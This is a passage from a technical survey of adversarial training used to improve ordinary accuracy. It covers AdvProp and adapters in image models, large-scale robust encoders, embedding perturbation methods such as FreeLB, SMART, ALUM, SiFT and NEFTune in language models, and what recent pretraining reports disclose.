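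The trade-off between robustness and accuracy may therefore be unavoidable with a finite dataset, even if it is not inherent. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) still described adversarial training as usually reducing accuracy, and traced part of the loss to features that the network never learns. Suppose that either ears or whiskers would identify a cat, and the network has already learned to detect ears. Learning to detect whiskers as well can only help in ordinary training, but in adversarial training a partly learned whisker detector gives the attacker something else to manipulate. The network may therefore do better without that detector, but it then fails on cats whose ears are out of view. This explanation rests on a simplified model of how networks learn, but it fits Yang and colleagues' view that the training method causes the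 trade-off.

### AdvProp turned the loss into a gain

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, set out to use attacks purely to improve accuracy. Their method, AdvProp, builds on the observation about batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer takes each internal signal $h$, subtracts its mean $\mu$ over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

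$$\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Adversarial images produce noticeably different means and variances from clean ones. A layer that normalises both together uses blended statistics that suit neither.

AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of these layers. At each step, the program attacks a batch of clean images through the auxiliary set. It then runs the clean images through the main set and the attacked images through the auxiliary set, and updates the network on the sum of the two losses:

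$$L(\theta,\phi_{\text{clean}},x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\phi_{\text{adv}},x+\delta,y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the shared parameters, and $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ for the two sets of normalisation layers. After training, engineers discard the auxiliary set, so the finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of Google image classifiers numbered from B0 (smallest) to B7. They tried attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1, 2, 3 or 4 levels.

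| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, 4-level attack | AdvProp, best of four attacks | Gain with the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 0.3 points |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 0.4 |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 0.2 |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 0.2 |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.3 |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0.6 |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.6 |
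| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 0.7 |

The gains for small networks are doubtful because picking the best of four attacks on the same test photographs inflates the result. The gains for B5 to B7 are more convincing because they came from the 4-level attack, with no such selection. With AdvProp, a larger network, B8, went from 84.8% to 85.5% on ImageNet, at the time the best result without extra training data. It beat a network with over nine times as many parameters that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. AdvProp also raised B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of harder pictures, from 37.7% to 44.7%.

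AdvProp is a clear case of capability spillover. It builds directly on PGD training, which researchers developed as a defence, but it improves ordinary accuracy.

The separate layers explain only part of the reversal. On ResNet-50, mixing clean and adversarial images without them lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. On EfficientNet-B7, however, plain mixing reached 85.1%, 0.1 points below AdvProp. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had used weaker networks and allowed pixel changes of 16 levels, not 4. A strong network seems able to handle both kinds of image without separate layers when the attack is mild.

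### A gain that needs only 768 extra parameters

*Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022), from DeepMind, found that mixed training depends on giving clean and adversarial images some trainable parameters of their own, so AdvProp's explanation based on batch statistics is incomplete. The paper first showed on ResNet-50 that the two kinds of image could share batch statistics as long as each had its own learned scale and offset. Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation, which treats each image separately and has no batch statistics, but it also needed separate scales and offsets to keep its robustness.

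Very few separate parameters were enough for a vision transformer to train on both clean and adversarial images. A vision transformer has a classification token, a learned vector that passes through the network alongside the image patches. Rebuffi and colleagues gave ViT-B/16, a standard transformer with 86 million parameters, one such token for clean images and another for adversarial ones, which added 768 parameters.

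| Training of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both kinds, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both kinds, two tokens, using the clean token | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both kinds, two tokens, using the adversarial token | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Giving the adversarial images slightly more weight raised clean accuracy to 83.76%, 1.12 points above ordinary training. But with the clean token in place, the network is as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as an ordinarily trained one. Swapping in the other token restores most of the robustness but loses the accuracy gain, so a company that adopted this method for its accuracy would gain no protection against these attacks.

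Pyramid Adversarial Training (Herrmann et al., 2022) is meant to help transformers by using a different attack, which alters the image at several scales at once, from broad regions down to single pixels. In Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison, it reached 83.14% on ViT-B/16 with all parameters shared, half a point above ordinary training. Combining its attack with the two tokens gave a clean accuracy of 83.62%, against 83.36% for the standard attack, but average accuracy over ImageNet and seven related test sets was almost the same for both attacks. The design of the attack seems to matter less than the separate parameters.

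These gains probably depend on how scarce the training data is. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on few images, most clearly with handwritten digits, and reduced it when they trained on many. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training works as a regulariser, and also AdvProp's larger gains on larger networks, which overfit more easily on a dataset of the same size. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Rebuffi and colleagues measured a gain of 2.4 points, about twice the gain on ImageNet. AdvProp's benefit, like that of ordinary augmentation, might therefore shrink or disappear in an encoder trained on billions of images, but none of these experiments tested that scale.

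### Seven passes instead of one

The main cost of training a network is in forward and backward passes, in which the program computes the network's answer and then the gradients. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, worked out the bill for AdvProp. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per image. AdvProp needs $K$ passes for an attack of $K$ steps, one to train on the attacked image and one to train on the clean image. For a dataset of $N$ images, one epoch costs

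$$KN+N+N=(K+2)N.$$

With the usual five attack steps, this is $7N$, seven times the compute of ordinary training. The formula slightly overstates the compute, because an attack needs gradients only for the image, not for the parameters.

Mei and colleagues also tested whether AdvProp helps when it uses no more compute than ordinary training. A ResNet-50 trained normally for 105 epochs reached 76.2% accuracy. AdvProp reached 77.0% at seven times the compute, but only 66.8% when they cut it to 15 epochs to match the compute of ordinary training. AdvProp with a one-step attack reached 77.5% at three times the compute and 73.9% at equal compute, still below ordinary training.

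Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images, uses one attack step, and reuses the attack's gradients to update the network. It takes no more compute than ordinary training and reached 76.5%, so AdvProp's gain on this network at equal compute is 0.3 points. However, Rebuffi and colleagues found that one-step attacks left their transformer more than a point below ordinary training, and they needed at least two steps to see any benefit.

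The extra computation that AdvProp requires could instead go toward training a bigger network. EfficientNet-B7 needs about twice as much computation per image as B6, so training it normally takes about twice as much as training B6 normally. Training B6 with AdvProp takes 7 times as much. B7 reaches 84.5% accuracy, and B6 with AdvProp reaches 84.8%. Compared with B7, the AdvProp network takes about three and a half times as much computation to train for an extra 0.3 points, but half as much to run. That could be worthwhile for a company that classifies enormous numbers of images. A research team trying to raise a benchmark score would do better to start with the larger network, at least until further enlargement stops helping.

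Ordinary augmentation was an alternative that took even less compute. AutoAugment, for example, needs no extra forward-backward passes once the search for good operations is over. On EfficientNet-B7, AutoAugment added 0.5 points over basic preprocessing, AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2. On the three smallest EfficientNets, AutoAugment did better than AdvProp with a 4-level attack.

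Training on more data can also provide some of AdvProp's benefit on damaged images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on ImageNet-C, a set of images altered by corruptions such as noise, blur and weather. For one size of model, the average failure rate was 28.9% after training on MetaCLIP, a collection of 400 million images, and 24.9% after training on a much larger version of it. OpenAI's original CLIP dataset gave 24.8%, so careful selection may matter as much as quantity. A developer who is already collecting more and better data gets this improvement along with higher accuracy. However, these figures don't measure robustness to deliberate attacks.

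Xie and colleagues publicly released EfficientNets trained with AdvProp. Mei and colleagues list later research that used it for object detection, learning from unlabelled images and training with very large batches. They name the computation it requires as a barrier to trying it on larger networks and datasets. The standard training recipes for DeiT, Swin, ConvNeXt and Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50s use no adversarial examples, and neither does the image augmentation described for SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder.

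### Adversarial training with a billion parameters

By 2024 it was clear that cost alone did not rule out large-scale adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained ViT-g/14, a transformer with one billion parameters, on more than a billion captioned images. Earlier adversarially trained models had at most about 200 million parameters. Their method, AdvXL, trains only on adversarial images, so its main purpose is robustness. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work, and the Center for AI Safety helped with computing.

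AdvXL saves computation by starting with small images and weak attacks. The billion-parameter model first trained on 5.12 billion samples, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, under two-step attacks. It then trained on 38.4 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels under three-step attacks, and finally on 6.4 million at 336 by 336. Because the images had captions instead of class labels, the image encoder learned to match each attacked image to its caption, using a frozen text encoder from an existing CLIP model.

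In tests on a smaller transformer, the shortcuts saved computation with little loss of accuracy. Shrinking first-stage images from 224 to 112 pixels a side cut computation by three-quarters, while clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under attack fell from 54.5% to 52.5%. Replacing three-step attacks with one-step attacks in the first stage halved the computation and left robustness unchanged. Without the short final stage, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%.

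The finished ViT-g/14 reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. The previous record was 59.6%. Changes in architecture had contributed to earlier gains. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) improved robustness by replacing a network's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. AdvXL's gain came mostly from scale, and its largest model used about twelve times as much computation as the previous record holder.

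Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which had a billion parameters and was trained on a billion images, scored 83.9% on clean images. They did not train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, so it is unknown how much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy at this scale. Much smaller models reached similar clean accuracy with ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B/16 scored 82.64% with less than a tenth of the parameters and only ImageNet as training data, and EfficientNet-B8 scored 84.8% with 88 million parameters.

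Scaling up looks more promising for robustness than for accuracy. AdvXL's clean accuracy rose from 73.0% for a small model trained on ImageNet to 83.3% for ViT-H/14, a large model trained on the billion-image collection. After the final high-resolution stage, ViT-H/14 and the bigger ViT-g/14 both reached 83.9% clean accuracy, but ViT-g/14 was more accurate under attack (71.0% against 69.8%).

Attack steps still add a lot of computation. With two-step attacks, each image in the first stage takes three forward-backward passes instead of one, so ordinary training could process about three times as many images with the same computation, and it could also use the small-image trick. A rich company could probably afford the extra computation for an image encoder, which is usually much smaller than the language model it is paired with. The loss of accuracy is harder to accept, because it would affect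 every user, while the protection matters only to those who face an attacker willing to make subtle changes to pixels. An attacker who wants to misdirect a multimodal assistant can also write an instruction on the image as visible text. Frontier laboratories now describe using adversarial training mainly against hostile text, late in training.

### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Researchers have since found a way to avoid most of the cost, by hardening an encoder after someone else has trained it. Robust CLIP, from 2024, starts with a finished CLIP image encoder $g_0$ and trains a copy $g$ so that attacked images produce nearly the same output as clean images did in the original:

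$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|^2\right].$$

This method doesn't need labels or captions. The new encoder's outputs stay close to the old one's, so an engineer can insert the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language part.

Work on such encoders continued through 2025 and 2026, including *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026). *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites several of these encoders, such as Sim-CLIP and a version of CLIP with a hardened text encoder.

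The old trade-offs carry over to these systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of adversarially trained encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open research model. With an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, the model's score for captioning everyday photographs was 77.3 on clean images, 53.5 under attacks of up to 4 levels, and 29.3 under attacks of up to 8. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, it scored 9.8 even without an attack. An assistant that could not read a street sign or a receipt would be of little commercial use, though part of this weakness may come from the small encoder rather than the adversarial training.

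No developer of a flagship model is publicly known to use a robust CLIP encoder, though this is weak evidence when the training recipe is secret. In published work, large checkpoints trained adversarially on images have been released, but the method has not become part of a standard recipe.

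## Did adversarial training of word embeddings survive the move to large language models?

Adversarial training of word embeddings survived only in part. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers raised language models' scores on ordinary tests by training them against small changes to the vectors that represent words, chosen to make the models' predictions worse. The method peaked with Microsoft's DeBERTa, which used it in the run that passed the human score on a leading benchmark. Later work on chat models replaced these computed changes with random noise, which takes less computation and did about as well or better in the few direct comparisons.

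### Why the attack moved from words to vectors

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, from 200 to 201, but can't make a similarly small change to a word. Replacing a word may also change what the sentence means, and with it the correct label. Language models make small changes possible because they first convert each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can be changed by any amount.

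Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, appear to have been the first to improve a text classifier this way. Let $s$ be the embeddings of a whole text, joined into one long vector, and $y$ its correct label. The program finds the direction that lowers the model's confidence in $y$ fastest, and moves the embeddings a distance $\epsilon$ that way:

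$$r=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s;\theta).$$

The model then trains on both $s$ and $s+r$. Miyato and colleagues first rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise the network could have learned embeddings so large that a shift of $\epsilon$ no longer mattered.

Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, set out as a general method, does the same without the label. It looks for the shift that changes the model's own prediction most, and penalises that change:

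$$\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s+r;\theta)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The formula uses no labels, so the model can also learn from unlabelled text. The method cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91% on a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training.

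Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow proposed the method purely as a regulariser, not as a defence, because a shifted vector matches no actual word and someone who types text into a system presumably can't reach its embeddings. The method still counts as robustness-derived because it was adapted directly from the adversarial training of image classifiers.

The researchers also tested whether random noise of the same size would work as well. Every adversarial version beat every random one. They argued that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so it hardly raises the loss.

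### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

By 2019, developers usually built a language system by fine-tuning a separate copy of a large pretrained model, such as Google's BERT or Facebook's RoBERTa, for each task. The standard test was GLUE, a set of nine English tasks. In two of them, RTE and MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in CoLA it judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

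Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied PGD, the multi-step attack from image research, to the embeddings during fine-tuning. Ordinary PGD training uses only the final attacked example to update the model. FreeLB also keeps the parameter gradients from the steps along the way, which cost almost nothing extra to compute, and updates the model once on their average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t}L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y)\right].$$

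Here $X$ stands for the embeddings, $K$ for the number of attack steps, and $\mathcal{I}_t$ for the region the attack can reach by step $t$. FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. The gain for RoBERTa-large was smaller, from 88.5 to 88.8, and both of those scores came from ensembles.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, went back to the label-free approach and added a penalty to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$:

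$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

For classification, $\ell_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. SMART also has a non-adversarial part that stops any single update from changing the model's predictions too much. With both parts, BERT-base improved from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE.

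The adversarial penalty deserves less credit for the large RTE gain than one might think. When Jiang and colleagues removed the penalty and kept the limit on updates, RTE accuracy was still 70.8%. When they kept the penalty and removed the limit, it was 71.2%. Either part alone produces nearly the whole gain, and the 0.4-point difference is about one pair on a development set of 276 sentence pairs. But on MNLI, which has far more test questions, removing the penalty erased 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained.

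Both methods work only at the fine-tuning stage. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the attack into pretraining with a method called ALUM. Its loss is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[l(f(x;\theta),y)+\alpha\max_\delta l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),f(x;\theta)\big)\right],$$

with a single attack step and a weight $\alpha$ of 10 in pretraining. They trained BERT-base on Wikipedia normally for 500,000 steps and with ALUM for another 500,000. Unusually for this literature, they also gave an ordinary BERT extra steps to match the training time.

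| Pretraining of BERT-base | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps, about the same time as ALUM | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| ALUM in the second half of 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

At equal training time, ALUM gained 0.8 points on MNLI, and 1.2 and 2.4 points on the two versions of SQuAD, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage. This is good evidence that adversarial training can also improve capability, and it comes from pretraining, where image researchers had found the extra computation hardest to justify. RoBERTa-large also gained 0.7 points on MNLI from 100,000 further steps with ALUM, but almost nothing from the same number of ordinary steps.

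Adversarial training improved the accuracy of text models, although it usually lowers that of image models. Liu and colleagues suggest that unlabelled data may let a model gain robustness without losing accuracy, and that shifting embeddings may keep the inputs more realistic than shifting pixels does. A simpler possibility is that the attacks were very mild. SMART and ALUM let each embedding value move by at most 0.00001, and AdvProp had already improved image classifiers with weak attacks.

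The models did get better at resisting real text written to fool them. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs people wrote to trick earlier models, ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 49.7% to 57.0%. But SMART had reached 57.1% on the same test by changing only the fine-tuning. A developer who cared about ANLI therefore had little reason to add adversarial pretraining, although combining the two methods added about a point on the development set.

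### DeBERTa's 0.1-point margin

In *DeBERTa* (2020), He, Liu and two colleagues applied the method to a prominent model. All four had worked on both SMART and ALUM. Adversarial fine-tuning tended to become unstable in their largest DeBERTa, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because the length of the embedding vectors varies more from word to word in larger models. Their fix, scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT), normalises the embeddings before perturbing them, much as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had done in 2016.

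The researchers used SiFT to fine-tune the model for SuperGLUE, a harder, eight-task successor to GLUE. It scored 89.9, becoming the first single model to pass the human baseline of 89.8. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, had scored 89.3.

The SuperGLUE results include no run without SiFT, so they don't show how much it contributed. Pengcheng He and colleagues write that they applied SiFT only to SuperGLUE, but an appendix reports GLUE scores with and without it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 91.17 without SiFT and 91.93 with it, a gain of 0.76 points, though the individual task scores in the same table imply a gain of about 0.9. Going from 900 million parameters to 1.5 billion had added only 0.31 points.

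If SiFT helped on SuperGLUE even a quarter as much as on GLUE, DeBERTa would have stayed below the human score without it. I think it probably did, since three of the eight SuperGLUE tasks have fewer than 600 training examples and a regulariser should be useful with so little data. A technique derived from robustness research would then be responsible for the timing of a famous milestone, but not for most of the progress towards it, because RoBERTa-large had scored 84.6 and SiFT can account for only a small part of the 5.3 points between the two models.

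DeBERTa counts as a documented flagship and led a major leaderboard, but it was an unusual frontier model because it needed separate fine-tuning for every task. SiFT was applied only during that fine-tuning, not during pretraining.

### Replacing the attack with noise

Even a one-step attack roughly doubles the cost of fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, asked whether the attack was needed at all. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's penalty on changed predictions but replaces the worst-case shift with a random one:

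$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)\ \text{or}\ z\sim\mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma).$$

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, R3F takes 4, and SMART or FreeLB takes at least 6. Aghajanyan and colleagues report that R3F matched or beat both methods on GLUE. Their comparison with SMART is convincing on the three tasks where they ran each method ten times, since R3F had the higher median and maximum. The comparison with FreeLB is weaker because it sets R3F's best result from ten runs against FreeLB's published medians. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) nevertheless accepts the ranking, using R3F as a baseline and leaving out FreeLB and SMART on the grounds that R3F had already beaten them.

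Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, simplified the idea further and applied it to large language models. NEFTune has no penalty term. During instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers, it simply adds noise to the embeddings of each example and trains as usual. The program draws every noise value uniformly between −1 and 1, then multiplies them all by

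$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}},$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the example, $d$ is the number of values in each embedding, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For $L=512$, $d=4096$ and $\alpha=5$, the multiplier is $5/\sqrt{512\times4096}\approx0.0035$, so no value moves by more than that.

The scaling keeps the total amount of noise steady whatever the length of the example. A uniform draw between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the noise vector for the whole example has a typical length of

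$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Ld}{3}}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt3}\approx2.9.$$

Spread over 512 tokens, the noise moves each token's embedding by about 0.13. Jain and colleagues checked 5,200 training examples and found that, for any $\alpha$ up to 15, the nearest word to every noisy embedding was still the original word. Noise this small can't simulate a word swap, so there is no reason to expect it to protect against an attacker who swaps words.

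Jain and colleagues, who introduced NEFTune, say they borrowed its scaling rule from adversarial machine learning, and they cite FreeLB. Tom Goldstein worked on both papers. FreeLB itself aimed at accuracy more than security, and NEFTune kept only its formula for the size of the noise and dropped the attack. NEFTune is therefore a borderline case under a strict reading of "direct ancestor".

Jain and colleagues reported large gains. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on four instruction datasets and scored it with AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 judges the model's answers to 805 requests to be better than those of an older OpenAI model.

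| Fine-tuning data | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, NEFTune | Average answer length, ordinary → NEFTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% | 375 → 1,062 characters |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% | 864 → 1,403 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% | 1,011 → 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% | 1,101 → 1,694 |

Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune with its predecessor, FreeLB. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with ChatGPT as the judge, FreeLB raised the win rate from 62.3% to 63.5% after tuning, while NEFTune raised it to 67.5%. It is unclear why noise does so well now when it lost every comparison in 2016. The models, tasks and scoring methods have all changed, and Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation for why NEFTune works.

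### Does NEFTune mostly make answers longer?

The last column of the table suggests that NEFTune scored better because its answers were longer, since judges tend to prefer longer answers. In the case where it helped most, NEFTune nearly tripled the length of the answers. The example answers in Alpaca average only 270 characters, so a model that copies them closely learns to be brief. Noise may simply make the model learn this brevity less well.

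Jain and colleagues tested on LLaMA-1 whether longer answers explained NEFTune's gains. Asking the ordinary model for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate from 32.4% to 48.0%, compared with 62.0% for NEFTune. Preventing it from stopping before 250 tokens made its answers slightly longer than NEFTune's, but its win rate was only 38.6%. They concluded that length alone could not explain the gains.

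Longer answers don't seem to explain all of NEFTune's gain, but they could well explain part of it. A single extra instruction recovered about half of the gain, with answers that were still much shorter than NEFTune's. Preventing a model from stopping is not a fair test of length, since it forces the model to ramble after it has finished answering. In a blind comparison of 140 pairs of answers, the researchers who developed NEFTune preferred it in 75% of the cases that weren't ties. GPT-4, comparing the same two models, preferred it 93% of the time, so the automatic judge probably exaggerates the benefit.

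*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects the win rate for answer length, which raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction generally moved proprietary models up the rankings, which fits the suspicion that open models had been exploiting the old metric's bias toward long answers. Rescoring NEFTune's models this way would be a much better test than any in the original paper.

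*SymNoise* (2023) reports an even higher win rate on Alpaca, 69.0%, with a different kind of noise. This is weak support for NEFTune because an independent replication would need its own baseline. The *SymNoise* baseline is the same 29.79%, so it appears to come from the NEFTune paper and not from a new training run.

NEFTune's gain, whatever its true size, is in conversation rather than in knowledge or reasoning. Scores stayed roughly unchanged on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, four standard multiple-choice tests. These results give much less reason to think NEFTune improves general capability than the 35-point rise on AlpacaEval does.

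### Who uses NEFTune

Hugging Face, which maintains some of the most widely used open software for language models, added NEFTune to its Transformers and TRL libraries in late 2023. Users only have to choose a value for $\alpha$ to turn it on.

At least one developer, the Chinese company 01.AI, has used NEFTune on one of its main models. Its 2024 technical report on the Yi models lists $\alpha=45$ for Yi-34B-Chat, three times the highest value that Jain and colleagues used for their main results. Yi-34B-Chat was a strong open model but not a frontier one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose too little about fine-tuning settings to show whether they use NEFTune.

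### Why the computed attack declined

Adversarial training of word embeddings helped most when a team had few labelled examples, as the gains on individual GLUE tasks show. One explanation for its decline is that training a model on a small labelled dataset for each task became less common.

| Task | Training examples | FreeLB on RoBERTa-large | SMART on RoBERTa-large | SiFT on DeBERTa 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
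| RTE | 2,500 | +1.5 | +5.4 | +2.6 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| QQP | 364,000 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

These tasks differ in more than size, so size may not explain the pattern. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by training on different fractions of one dataset, SNLI. Adding SMART to a model already trained on several tasks gained 0.6 points with 549 examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936, and 0.1 with all 549,367. On a much smaller dataset, SciTail, the gain stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 throughout. So the benefit seems to fade only with tens of thousands of examples or more.

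From 2020, GPT-3 and its successors made much of this fine-tuning unnecessary. A user could describe a task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, so there was no longer a training run in which to use SMART or FreeLB. Developers still fine-tuned their models to follow instructions, but on broad collections of requests instead of 2,500 sentence pairs.

A related explanation is that a regulariser helps little where overfitting is rare. ALUM's benefit in pretraining is consistent with this, because BERT's million steps on 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia repeated the same text many times, whereas later language models see most of their pretraining text about once. NEFTune fits the explanation too. Its model had a higher loss on the Alpaca examples it trained on and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, as expected if it overfitted less. 01.AI's heavy use of noise also fits,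 since it fine-tuned Yi on fewer than 10,000 dialogues.

The extra compute is a weaker explanation for why developers left adversarial training out of fine-tuning than out of pretraining. Pengcheng He and colleagues needed 30 days on 16 servers to pretrain their largest model, while a typical fine-tuning run took an hour or two on one server, so doubling that time would matter little. More importantly, random noise seemed to offer the same benefit with less compute, and developers could find bigger gains elsewhere. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) changed the pretraining task from filling in missing words to spotting replaced ones, and the base-sized model gained 2.5 points on MNLI, compared with the 0.3 points SiFT had added to the largest DeBERTa model.

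None of this rules out training with computed attacks on a large model's internal vectors, which safety researchers have since revived to suppress harmful behaviour. But the closest thing to a direct test of whether the method raises ordinary test scores is FreeLB on a 7-billion-parameter model, where it gained 1.2 points and simple noise gained four times as much.

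## What do the published pretraining recipes of language models contain?

The latest reports from DeepSeek and Google on their open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, mention no adversarial training, embedding noise or dropout in pretraining. The closest they come to a robustness method is a small change in how DeepSeek splits its training text into pieces. A developer with trillions of words of fresh text has good reasons to leave such methods out, but these reasons weaken once it has to reuse the same text. Too little is public about the closed frontier models to tell whether their pretraining includes these methods.

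### What the reports list

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek trained the larger of its two models, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The pretraining section lists the learning rates, batch sizes, loss weights and even the constant of $10^{-20}$ that keeps the optimiser from dividing by zero. The only conventional regulariser it lists is weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every step.

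Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is much briefer. Its pretraining section covers the data, tokenizer and filtering, and otherwise refers readers to a similar procedure for Gemma 3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open-source models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, gives optimiser settings for models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. These settings include weight decay and gradient clipping but have no entry for dropout or noise.

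Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3, describes the model's architecture and several measures for stable training in its launch post. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits part of the model's efficiency to "refined training and data recipes" but does not name a regulariser.

*ArchSpace* (2026) lists architecture settings for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, from which readers can infer little about how the developers trained the models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) opens its pretraining section with a list of stages. Nvidia trained both models for a trillion tokens to imitate the next-larger Nemotron 3 model, so a regulariser used on that larger model could have influenced them indirectly.

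| Model | Part checked | Robustness-derived method in pretraining | Stability measures listed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | *DeepSeek-V4*, section 4 | Random token splitting, a borderline case | Clamped activations, delayed routing |
| Gemma 4 | *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, section 2 | None named | Query-key normalisation |
| K2-Horizon | *K2-Horizon*, section 3.1.2 | None named | Gradient clipping |
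| Kimi K3 | Launch post by Kimi, architecture part | None named | A new activation function, balanced routing |
| Olmo 3 | *ArchSpace*, appendix A | Architecture settings cannot settle it | Query-key normalisation |
| Qwen3.5 | *ArchSpace*, appendix A | Architecture settings cannot settle it | RMS normalisation |
| Nemotron 3.5 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, opening of section 2 | A list of stages cannot settle it | None in the list |

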